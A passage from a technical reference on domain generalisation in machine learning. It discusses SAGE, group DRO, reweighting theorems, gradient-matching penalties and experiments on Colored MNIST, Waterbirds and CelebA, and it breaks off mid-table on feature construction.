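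The theorem directly applies to few practical cases. It describes the limit of many domains, while the DomainBed datasets leave two to five domains for training. With three domains, $m^{-3/2}$ is 58% of $1/m$, so the neglected terms may not be small. The theorem also requires positive curvature in every direction. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the predictions unchanged. The loss is flat along that direction, and $\bar H^{-1}$ does not exist.

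### How SAGE trains a network

SAGE builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient at the original position. SAGE changes both the trial movement and the final update:

1. Compute each domain's gradient, the pooled gradient of all domains, and the average cosine $S$ between pairs of domain gradients.
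2. Set the noise level to $\beta=\gamma(1-S)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant.
3. For each weight matrix $W$, write the pooled gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. Move $W$ by $\rho\,\|W\|_F\,UV^\top$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the movement.
4. Compute the pooled gradient at the new position and restore the original parameters.
5. Add random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every component of that gradient, and use the result for the update.

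Replacing $\Sigma$ with equal values gives every direction in the layer's gradient the same weight. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, SAM moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while SAGE moves equally far in both. SAGE also scales the movement in proportion to the size of the layer's weights, $W$. It approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of matrix multiplication and needs no second derivatives. Like SAM, SAGE takes about twice as much computation to train as ERM.

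SAGE's noise is a simpler version of the search in Gradient-Guided Annealing, without the check that keeps a random change only if gradient agreement improves. For domain gradients of (1, 2) and (1, −1), the cosine is −0.32 and the noise level is $1.32\gamma$. The noise is as likely to reduce agreement as to improve it, so it can only make the model less likely to stay where the gradients conflict.

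Ballas and Diou describe the theorem as motivation for the algorithm and have not shown that either of the algorithm's components reduces the term it targets. SAGE always favours flatter regions, although the theorem implies that too little curvature increases the excess loss when domains disagree.

Despite its similar name, sharpness-aware gradient matching (SAGM) computes both of the gradients it matches from the pooled data, one at the current parameters and the other after SAM's trial movement. Pengfei Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. If two equally large domains have gradients of 3 and −1 at both positions, the pooled gradient is 1 each time, so the two pooled gradients match perfectly even though the domains' gradients have opposite signs.

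## What theory guarantees for the two families

If a model's expected loss is at most 0.4 on every training group, it is also at most 0.4 on every mixture of those groups, since no mixture has a higher expected loss than the worst single group. Group DRO trains a model to minimise this limit, which applies even when the test set contains only the rarest group.

ERM gives a much weaker limit on each group's loss. Losses are never negative, so an overall average loss of $\bar L$ only implies that a group with share $p_g$ of the data has an average loss of at most $\bar L/p_g$. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the invented photographs, so an overall average loss of 0.05 still allows an average loss of 2.0 on that group.

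Neither limit applies to a domain outside the mixtures. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has an error of at most 20% on any mixture of the training domains, but 90% in the test domain. When no training group contains the kind of image being tested, as with the sketches in PACS, the loss on those images is not part of any group's loss, so it can take any value.

Even for mixtures, the guarantee concerns the expected loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that when a network fits its training data perfectly, its expected loss on the worst group can be much higher than its training loss on that group.

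### When a network fits every training image

If the average of non-negative losses is zero, every image's loss is zero, and so is every group's. The same parameters then minimise both the ERM and group DRO objectives. A network that recognises the animal and one that uses the background and memorises the exceptions can both reach zero loss on either objective.

Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but the argument still holds approximately. On Waterbirds, if the average training loss is 0.0001, the smallest group's loss can be at most about 0.009, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve.

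A large network has many parameter settings that fit the training data. The objective does not distinguish between them, but the training algorithm might affect which one the network reaches, and changing the loss weights during training could in principle lead to a better one.

### Reweighting changes the path but not the endpoint

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that generalized reweighting does not improve over ERM in several settings. Generalized reweighting covers all methods that give each training image a weight at every step and then take a gradient step on the weighted average loss. This class includes ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

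Their simplest result is for a linear model with prediction $\theta\cdot x$ and squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$. The inputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as images. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to values that depend on the training data and their starting values, but not on the weights.

The proof starts from the gradient for image $i$, which is $(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$, a multiple of the input. However the images are weighted, training can therefore only change the parameters by a sum of multiples of the inputs, and exactly one such sum fits all the images.

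For example, suppose two images have inputs $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, both have the target value 1, and the parameters start at zero. Every reweighting method that reaches zero loss ends at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. The parameters $(0,0,1)$ also fit both images, using only the feature that the images share, but no choice of weights leads to them because they are not a linear combination of the two inputs.

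Zhai and colleagues also show that the training loss goes to zero if the step size is small enough and each image's weight settles at a positive value. They checked this with a linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

A similar theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. Such networks behave almost like linear models because each parameter moves very little during training. The difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network is at most a constant times the width to the power −1/4, so making the networks 16 times as wide halves this bound.

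An L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters close to their starting values, makes the endpoint depend on the weights. But the effect is small unless the penalty also worsens the fit. Suppose two images have inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, the target is 1 for both, and the penalty is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The prediction for an image with weight $q_i$ is then $q_i/(q_i+\mu)$:

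| Penalty strength $\mu$ | Predictions with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Predictions with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 and 0.998 | 0.990 and 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.09 and 0.47 |

The general theorem similarly shows that if a very wide network trained with the penalty still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

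Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy, for which the results are weaker. A linear model that can separate the classes keeps lowering this loss by increasing its parameters without limit. The direction of the parameters converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, again regardless of the weights. Zhai and colleagues do not prove this for networks without a penalty, because the linear approximation fails as the parameters grow.

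The theorems also assume unlimited training time, and those for networks require a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They do not cover training with early stopping or a strong penalty, where Sagawa and colleagues found large gains from group DRO. The endpoint of training depends on the starting point and the data, so pretraining and additional images can still improve it. Zhai and colleagues recommend both, along with loss functions that give small groups larger margins.

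### Gradient penalties at zero loss

When every image has zero loss, every image's gradient is also zero. IGA therefore does not penalise a perfect fit, whichever features the model uses. Shi and colleagues raised this objection against IGA, and it also applies to Fishr. The inner-product reward can still favour a model with a worse fit.

Zhai and colleagues' theorems do not cover gradient penalties, which add second-derivative terms to each update, but their proof extends to these penalties for linear models with squared loss. In that case, the loss gradient for an image depends on the parameters only through the prediction $\theta\cdot x_i$, so the gradient of any penalty built from such gradients is still a linear combination of the inputs. If IGA, Fishr or inner-product matching reaches zero loss in the two-image example, it also ends at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$.

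AND-mask can reach a different solution because it treats each parameter separately. If each image is its own domain, the gradients at the start are (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −1). The mask keeps only the third coordinate, so training ends at (0, 0, 1). For a new image that has only the shared feature, this model correctly predicts 1, while the models from the other methods predict 2/3. The mask works here because each feature has its own parameter, which is rarely true in a deep network.

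Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader negative result for linear classifiers. Their inputs have the form

$$x=y\,(\mu_c+a\,\mu_s)+\text{noise},$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $\mu_c$ is the direction of the invariant feature, and $\mu_s$ is the direction of the spurious one. The number $a$ differs between domains. It could be 1 in one training domain and 0 in the other, while a test domain may have any value from −1 to 1. A classifier with weights $w$ receives the signal $w\cdot\mu_c+a\,w\cdot\mu_s$. If the spurious part is at least as large as the invariant part, some value of $a$ cancels the signal completely, and the error there is 50%.

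Wald and colleagues show that for some feature strengths, noise levels and numbers of dimensions, this happens with at least 99% probability to any learned classifier that separates the training data with a chosen positive margin, regardless of the penalty used in training. A classifier that separates the data using only the invariant feature exists, but the training data do not contain enough information to identify it. Masking individual parameters does not help either, because the feature directions are random.

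A method that does not fit all the training data can succeed in the same settings. It trains one classifier per domain on half the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only two parameters, so it has little capacity to memorise.

In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, group DRO, V-REx and other methods did better than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. With more dimensions they fitted the training data perfectly, and their accuracy on the worst test domain approached ERM's. The theorem shows that such settings exist, which rules out a general guarantee for methods that always fit their training data, but it doesn't show that such settings are typical of images.

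### Invariance does not require equal gradients

In their paper on Gradient-Guided Annealing, Ballas and Diou argue that equal expected gradients across domains are necessary for invariance, which would strengthen the case for gradient alignment. They assume that an image depends on a class-specific part, a domain-specific part and noise. They argue that if a model ignores the domain-specific part, its losses and gradients must have the same expected values in every domain.

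A linear model gives a counterexample, which is this reference's own calculation. Suppose the second input feature, $x_2$, depends only on the domain, with a mean of −2.5 in one domain and 2.5 in the other, as in Ballas and Diou's synthetic data. The model gives this feature a weight of zero, so its predictions are invariant. Suppose also that its residual, the prediction minus the target, averages 0.2 in both domains and is unrelated to $x_2$. With squared loss, the gradient for the weight on $x_2$ is the average of the residual times $x_2$:

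$$0.2\times(-2.5)=-0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times2.5=0.5.$$

The model is invariant, but its gradients for this weight have opposite signs. The argument is wrong because the gradient depends on the input as well as the prediction and the label.

The conflict disappears when the average residual is zero. A constant term makes this easy, because its gradient is 0.2 in both domains and the same correction therefore reduces the loss in both. The counterexample thus mostly concerns models that have not finished training. But Gradient-Guided Annealing searches for gradient agreement early in training, when average residuals may well be nonzero, so it could pass over an invariant model and select another.

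Matching gradient variances is more demanding than matching average gradients. Suppose the residual has mean zero and variance 0.04 and is independent of $x_2$, which has a variance of 0.5 and means of 1 and 3 in the two domains. The average gradients for the weight on $x_2$ are then both zero, but their variances are $0.04\times1.5=0.06$ and $0.04\times9.5=0.38$. A variance-matching penalty on this weight would increase the loss of a model that already ignores the feature.

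The claim does hold for a classifier layer if the joint distribution of its input features and the label is the same in every domain. This supports comparing gradients only in the final layer, as Fishr does, although the features entering that layer may not be invariant during training. In their later paper on SAGE, Ballas and Diou describe gradient alignment as necessary only "under certain assumptions".

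### Agreement does not imply invariance

Gradients also align across domains when the domains share a spurious feature. Suppose photographs of cows and camels come from two countries, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the photographs from each. Shape, as far as a simple model can measure it, predicts the correct label for 75%. For a linear model with cross-entropy loss, zero weights, and both features coded as 1 or −1, the gradient for the background and shape weights is (−0.45, −0.25) in both countries.

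The distance between the gradients is zero and all their signs agree. The background accounts for about 76% of the inner product, so rewarding the inner product favours the background over shape. V-REx and group DRO with countries as groups would not discourage using the background either, because a classifier that uses only the background has the same loss in both countries.

Shi and colleagues claim only that a positive inner product indicates features that are invariant across the training domains. Whether those features stay invariant in a new domain depends on how the training domains differ. In this example, a third country with different backgrounds might help.

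### When ERM is minimax optimal

A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a better worst-case guarantee. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove that ERM has this property, up to a constant factor, in a game with many rounds. In each round, the learner chooses parameters, an opponent chooses a mixture of the domains as the test distribution, and the learner then sees that distribution and can update the model. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

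$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta),$$

where $f_t$ is the expected loss on the distribution in round $t$. The second sum is the loss of the best single model in hindsight.

The earlier losses $L_1=\theta^2$ and $L_2=4(\theta-1)^2$ show how this differs from minimising the worst loss. After seeing each domain once, ERM chooses $\theta=0.8$ and group DRO chooses $\theta=2/3$, which has the lower worst-case loss for a single round. Suppose the opponent then chooses domain 1 in every round. If group DRO keeps minimising the worst loss over both domains, its loss stays at 0.44. ERM counts each new round as another domain, so its loss falls to 0.16 after five rounds and 0.04 after fifteen.

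Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the domains have no common minimum, the opponent can force any learner's regret to grow at least in proportion to $\log T$. ERM's regret grows no faster than this. The result assumes that every domain's expected loss is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive value) and that the learner has access to whole distributions instead of samples. The losses of deep networks are not strongly convex, and they have many minima that may generalise differently.

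They also consider an opponent who can use limited negative weights, as in MM-REx. Subtracting one convex loss from another can produce a non-convex loss. In the example, $2L_1-L_2=-2\theta^2+8\theta-4$, which curves downwards. If the opponent can respond to the learner's choice in each round, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round goes to zero. If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, an algorithm can guarantee this, but the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist.

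Regret must then grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$. ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this rate, provided it can solve the difficult optimisation problem in each round. So even here, no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

These theorems compare methods that keep learning as domains arrive, in a setting where the opponent can only use weighted combinations of known domains. They therefore do not show that ERM is the best choice for a single unseen domain. Invariance methods assume more about how domains differ and could do better when their assumptions are correct.

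### The case for matching gradients and features together

In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) allow test domains that are not mixtures of the training domains. They assume instead that the training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains, and that the test domains are independent of the training domains. They aim to make a large difference between the training and test losses unlikely.

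They use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another and is zero when the two are independent. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, $D_i$ the $i$th of $m$ training domains, $L_s$ the average expected loss on those domains, and $L$ the expected loss over all possible domains. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then

$$\Pr\big(|L_s-L|\ge\epsilon\big)\le\frac{M}{m\epsilon\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(\hat\theta;D_i)}+\frac1\epsilon\,\mathbb E\,|L_D-L|,$$

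where $L_D$ is the loss on a new random domain. The first term is small if the trained parameters reveal little about any one training domain. Dong and colleagues show that $I(\hat\theta;D_i)$ is at most the sum, over all training steps, of the information that each update gives about $D_i$. Matching the distributions of the domains' gradients is meant to reduce this information.

A second bound covers the loss on the test domains, $L_t$. If $z$ denotes the features that the classifier receives and $D$ a random domain, then

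$$\Pr\big(L_t-L\ge\epsilon\big)\le\frac{M}{\epsilon\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(z;D)}+\frac{2L^*}{\epsilon},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss over all domains that any classifier could achieve with these features. This bound also requires a loss that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, which is true of the error rate but not of cross-entropy. Matching the features across domains reduces $I(z;D)$, and also helps to control the last term of the first bound.

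Colored MNIST shows why matching features is not enough. If colour is the only feature and both colours are equally common in every domain, the feature distributions match perfectly and $I(z;D)=0$. If the three domains are equally likely, colour agrees with the label for 60% of the digits on average, so $L^*=0.4$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound on the probability is then 8, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. The relation between colour and label still differs between domains, which makes their gradients differ, so gradient matching can detect the change.

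Gradient matching does not directly control how the features change in a new domain. No test images are available during training, so a method can only match features between the training domains. Dong and colleagues show that this is a reasonable substitute when $I(\hat\theta;D_i)$ is small, and gradient matching is meant to keep it small.

The bounds explain why the two kinds of matching could work together, but they are too loose to predict accuracy. Even with $L^*=0$, the second bound on a 10-point rise in the error rate is below 1 only if $I(z;D)$ is below 0.02. For comparison, $I(z;D)$ is 0.69 for two equally likely domains that the features distinguish perfectly. The bounds, like SAGE's theorem, also assume that the domains come from a common distribution. This is plausible for hospitals sampled from one health system, but harder to justify for the four image styles in PACS, which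 researchers selected for their differences.

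## Experiments on images with known spurious features

Most of the theorems assume linear models, convex losses or unlimited training, so they don't show what happens in an ordinary deep network. When researchers know which feature is spurious, they can test this directly by comparing accuracy on images where the feature agrees with the label and on images where it does not. A small gap means that the network no longer relies on that feature. The result covers only that feature, whereas a new camera or drawing style changes many features at once, most of them unlabelled.

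### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of labelled photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

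CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute for blond hair.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
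| | Men without blond hair | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Women without blond hair | 71,629 | 44.0% |

In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images. In CelebA, by contrast, a classifier that uses only gender would label nobody blond, because 76% of the women are not blond either. Low accuracy on blond men may therefore come partly from the rarity of blond hair, not only from its link with gender.

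The validation and test sets of Waterbirds show each class equally often on land and on water. This gives more precise estimates for the rare groups, but it also makes it easier to find settings that reduce the model's reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which is what most users would have.

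### Group DRO and regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on both datasets, first training to convergence with standard settings. They then tried two ways to keep the network from fitting every training image: a much stronger penalty on large weights, and stopping after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

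| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the CelebA result matches the zero-loss argument, since both models fit nearly all the training images and have the same worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds result matches it less well, because group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher even though both models classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as performing similarly. The gain shows that the theorems on reweighting do not always predict what happens in practice, though it does not contradict them, because they do not cover a ResNet trained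 with cross-entropy.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Under it, a network can no longer fit all the training images. ERM lost accuracy on the rare groups, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. The corresponding figures for group DRO were 97.5% and 93.4%.

Comparing the methods at the same strong penalty exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because that penalty makes ERM worse. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 63 points higher than ERM's when both use the strong penalty, but only about 25 points higher when ERM uses its standard settings. Adjusting for group size raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the adjustment also lowered average accuracy by about three points.

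For a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, keeping the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included upweighting, which draws training images from every group with equal probability.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

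Upweighting achieves nearly nine tenths of group DRO's gain on both datasets. The remaining difference is about two reported standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune, the constant in the group-size adjustment. So most of the improvement on these images comes from giving the rare groups more weight. There is much weaker evidence that the weights need to change with the losses.

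### Balancing the data

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with four ways of balancing a dataset. Two draw classes or groups equally often, and two discard images until all classes or groups are the same size. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

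| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 ± 7.7% | 85.6 ± 0.2% |
| Draw classes equally often | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
| Discard images to equalise classes | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 82.4 ± 1.7% |
| Draw groups equally often | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Discard images to equalise groups | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.1% |
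| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |

Discarding images to make the groups equal in size achieved about four fifths of group DRO's gain on CelebA and did slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds. On both image datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the methods that use group labels in training. But group DRO had a clear lead on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method.

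The most surprising result in the table is ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The two results for group DRO differ by only about four points. Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties, whereas the earlier search used one batch size and a fixed learning rate for each penalty. The wider search is a plausible reason for the difference, though neither paper isolates its effect. With the stronger baseline, group DRO's gain shrinks from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA.

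Equalising the groups in Waterbirds leaves only 224 training images, less than 5% of the original set. Training on so few images is presumably possible because the pretrained network has already learned much about how birds and backgrounds look. Training on the reduced data was about seven times faster than group DRO, less sensitive to the penalty, and stable over long runs.

That stability fits Zhai and colleagues' theorems. Discarding an image changes the data the network has to fit, so it can change the endpoint of training, unlike reweighting. In a synthetic example from Idrissi and colleagues, a linear model trained on reweighted groups did well at first but lost worst-group accuracy as training continued.

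Balancing classes needs no group labels, but it does not change the correlation within each class. On Waterbirds, it raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, while 95% of the waterbirds still appear on water. It would have no effect on the earlier cow and camel photographs, where the two classes are already equally common.

### Where group labels matter most

The comparison used group labels in the validation set to choose settings for every method, including ERM. Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. The following figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over their two image and two text datasets.

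| | No group labels in validation | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (no group labels in training) | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Group DRO (group labels in training) | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Ordinary training could reach 73.5% with group labels only for validation, while group DRO would reach 65.6% with group labels only for training. Validation sets are also usually much smaller than training sets, so labelling them takes less work. But this result also means that much of the score of a method advertised as working without group labels may come from the labels used to tune it.

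These labels help only with the shift they describe. Waterbirds has the same kinds of background in training and testing, so a good score on it does not show how well a network would classify birds in a city.

### Gradient noise as a regulariser

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, looked for a better way to make training accuracy on a rare group carry over to new images. They started from differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one training example has little effect on the probability of any training result. The usual private training algorithm limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the average.

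Kulynych and colleagues prove that this guarantee also limits how far a model's behaviour can differ between training and test data. For any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on an example and the trained model, such as whether the model misclassifies it, the expected difference is at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\epsilon}+1},$$

where smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The limit is loose at common settings. With $\delta$ close to zero, it is about 0.05 for $\epsilon=0.1$ but 0.76 for $\epsilon=2$, so at the second setting an error rate of 10% in training could still be 86% in testing. The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

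Where privacy was not the aim, they kept the noise but dropped the limit on gradient length, which also removed the privacy guarantee. On CelebA, they compared the noise with a tuned weight penalty for three methods of helping the rare groups. Two of these are importance sampling, which draws rare images more often, and importance weighting, which draws images as usual but multiplies the loss of rare ones.

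| Method | Weight penalty | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 82.4 ± 0.5% | 84.9 ± 1.0% |
| Importance weighting | 89.0 ± 0.9% | 88.5 ± 0.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.5 ± 0.8% | 83.3 ± 0.5% |

Ordinary training with the weight penalty scored 73.0%. Noise helped importance sampling, made little difference to importance weighting and slightly hurt group DRO. On species photographs from iNaturalist, noise lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 67.3% to 56.4%. So noise can replace the weight penalty in some cases, but these results do not support using it by default.

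On CelebA, importance weighting, which uses fixed weights, improved on ordinary training by more than group DRO did, with or without noise. Importance sampling and importance weighting aim at the same average objective, but their scores differ by 6.6 points when the weight penalty is used. When two versions of one idea differ this much, it is hard to attribute a gain of a few points to the group DRO objective itself. All three methods need group labels for every training image.

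### Colored MNIST

The standard test of this kind for the gradient methods is Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5. Colour agrees with the label for 90% or 80% of the digits, depending on the training domain, but for only 10% in the test domain. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a network that recognises every digit by shape scores 75%.

Ramé and colleagues compared several methods using a small network and settings that earlier researchers had tuned for IRM. They also tested each trained network on grey digits, which shows how well it performs when colour gives no information.

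| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, colours reversed | Test accuracy, grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all layers | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Fishr and V-REx clearly suppress the known spurious feature. However, ERM does as well as any other method on grey digits, which is not apparent from the headline scores. The ERM network has learned to recognise shape but relies on colour when both are present. In this experiment, the penalties therefore mainly change which learned features the network uses.

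The highest test score is also not the best sign of invariance to colour. A network that ignored colour would do about equally well with reversed colours and with grey digits, as Fishr does when it compares gradients in all layers. The version that compares only the earlier layers scores 65.6% in training, 70.0% on grey digits and 73.8% with reversed colours. This suggests that it has learned to use colour slightly in the opposite direction to the training correlation, which helps only because the test domain reverses that correlation.

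ERM fails largely because of the flipped labels, which make shape a weaker predictor than colour. When Ramé and colleagues left the labels unflipped, ERM reached 91.8% accuracy with reversed colours. V-REx and the classifier-only version of Fishr reached 95.3%, while IRM reached only 82.2%. The usual version of the dataset therefore tests a special case in which the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training domain.

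With settings chosen on test-domain data, the mean accuracies over the three held-out domains in DomainBed's version were:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% |
| AND-mask | 58.6% |
| Group DRO, domains as groups | 61.1% |
| Fish | 61.8% |
| SAND-mask | 62.3% |
| IGA, with Fishr's warm-up and moving average | 65.2% |
| V-REx | 67.0% |
| Fishr | 68.8% |

The methods score almost the same when they are tuned without test data. Shi and colleagues list ten methods with settings chosen on the training domains, including ERM, group DRO and Fish, and all score between 51.5% and 52.0%.

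They cluster there because only one of the three held-out domains tests whether a method avoids colour. If the held-out domain is the one with 90% or 80% agreement, the reversed domain is part of the training data. Colour then agrees with the label for only 45% or 50% of the training digits, so any sensible method uses shape and can score up to 75%. If the reversed domain is held out, a network that uses colour scores 10%. The mean of 75, 75 and 10 is about 53%. Validation on the training domains cannot prevent this failure, because a network that uses colour scores 85% on those images and one that uses shape scores 75%.

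### CdSprites-N

Fish does much better on CdSprites-N, a dataset that Shi and colleagues designed. It contains simple squares and ovals in $N$ training domains. Each domain has its own two colours, one for squares and one for ovals, so either colour or shape is enough to classify every training image. The test set assigns the $2N$ training colours to shapes at random, so a network that relies on colour performs at chance level.

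All methods reached 100% training accuracy. Fish and direct gradient matching passed 90% test accuracy with ten or more domains and came close to 100% with twenty or more. ERM stayed near 50% with up to twenty domains and reached 95% only with forty or more, when a network would have to memorise at least 80 colours to avoid learning shape. ERM can therefore learn shape if it has enough domains, but gradient matching needs far fewer.

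In the ten-domain experiment, Shi and colleagues also ran Fish on images grouped at random instead of by domain. Test accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as ERM, so the gain depends on the domain labels and not only on taking several small steps before each update.

CdSprites-N is close to ideal for Fish because each training domain has its own spurious colours, unlike Colored MNIST, where the same two colours help predict the label in both training domains. A collection of real photographs could resemble either dataset.

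### The starting point and the timing of the penalty

Ramé and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST for 501 epochs, keeping the penalty weak for the first 190 and then abruptly raising it to a very large value. Earlier researchers had chosen the same point to raise the penalty for IRM. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) examined how much the results depend on such choices.

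One experiment compared nine methods, including V-REx, IGA, Fish and Fishr, on Colored MNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ordinary training. Each method was tested at five penalty strengths, and its stopping time was chosen by test accuracy, which favoured the methods. Without ordinary training first, all nine failed at every penalty strength. With ordinary training, the results varied irregularly with the number of epochs, and too many epochs could lower test accuracy by more than 20%. None of the methods matched the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained on shape alone.

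Training from a random start probably fails because a network can satisfy the penalties without learning anything. If it ignores the image and gives both labels a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 in every domain, and the mean and variance of its classifier's gradients are also the same in every domain. The V-REx, IGA and Fishr penalties on the classifier are then zero, and the network's accuracy is about 50%. Starting with ordinary training moves the network away from this solution and provides features to select from.

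Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the penalties would at least preserve a good solution. They trained a network to use only shape, on digits without the colour feature, then continued training it on the coloured digits with the strongest penalty in their search. In all six methods they report, including V-REx, IGA and Fishr, test accuracy moved away from its starting value as the network began to use colour. They left out Fish because it failed to learn the task. Either the penalties are still too weak to prevent this change, or some solutions that use colour also satisfy them. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but in both cases a low penalty is poor evidence that a network has stopped using the spurious feature.

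Their remedy is to give the network a varied set of features before applying any penalty. Their procedure, which they call Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data and divide the images into those it classifies correctly and those it does not.
2. Train a new network to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. On Colored MNIST, colour is mostly right in one group and wrong in the other, so the new network has to find a different feature.
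3. Repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, adding the new groups each time.
4. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, so that it contains all their features.

The discovery rounds are themselves a form of group DRO, with groups that come from the networks' mistakes instead of labels. Test accuracy on Colored MNIST then depended strongly on the starting point:

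| Method | Random start | Start from ERM | Start from Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 54.0 ± 2.4% | 68.9 ± 1.1% | 66.5 ± 1.5% |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0% | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 70.3 ± 0.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8 ± 0.6% | 65.5 ± 1.1% | 69.8 ± 0.6% |

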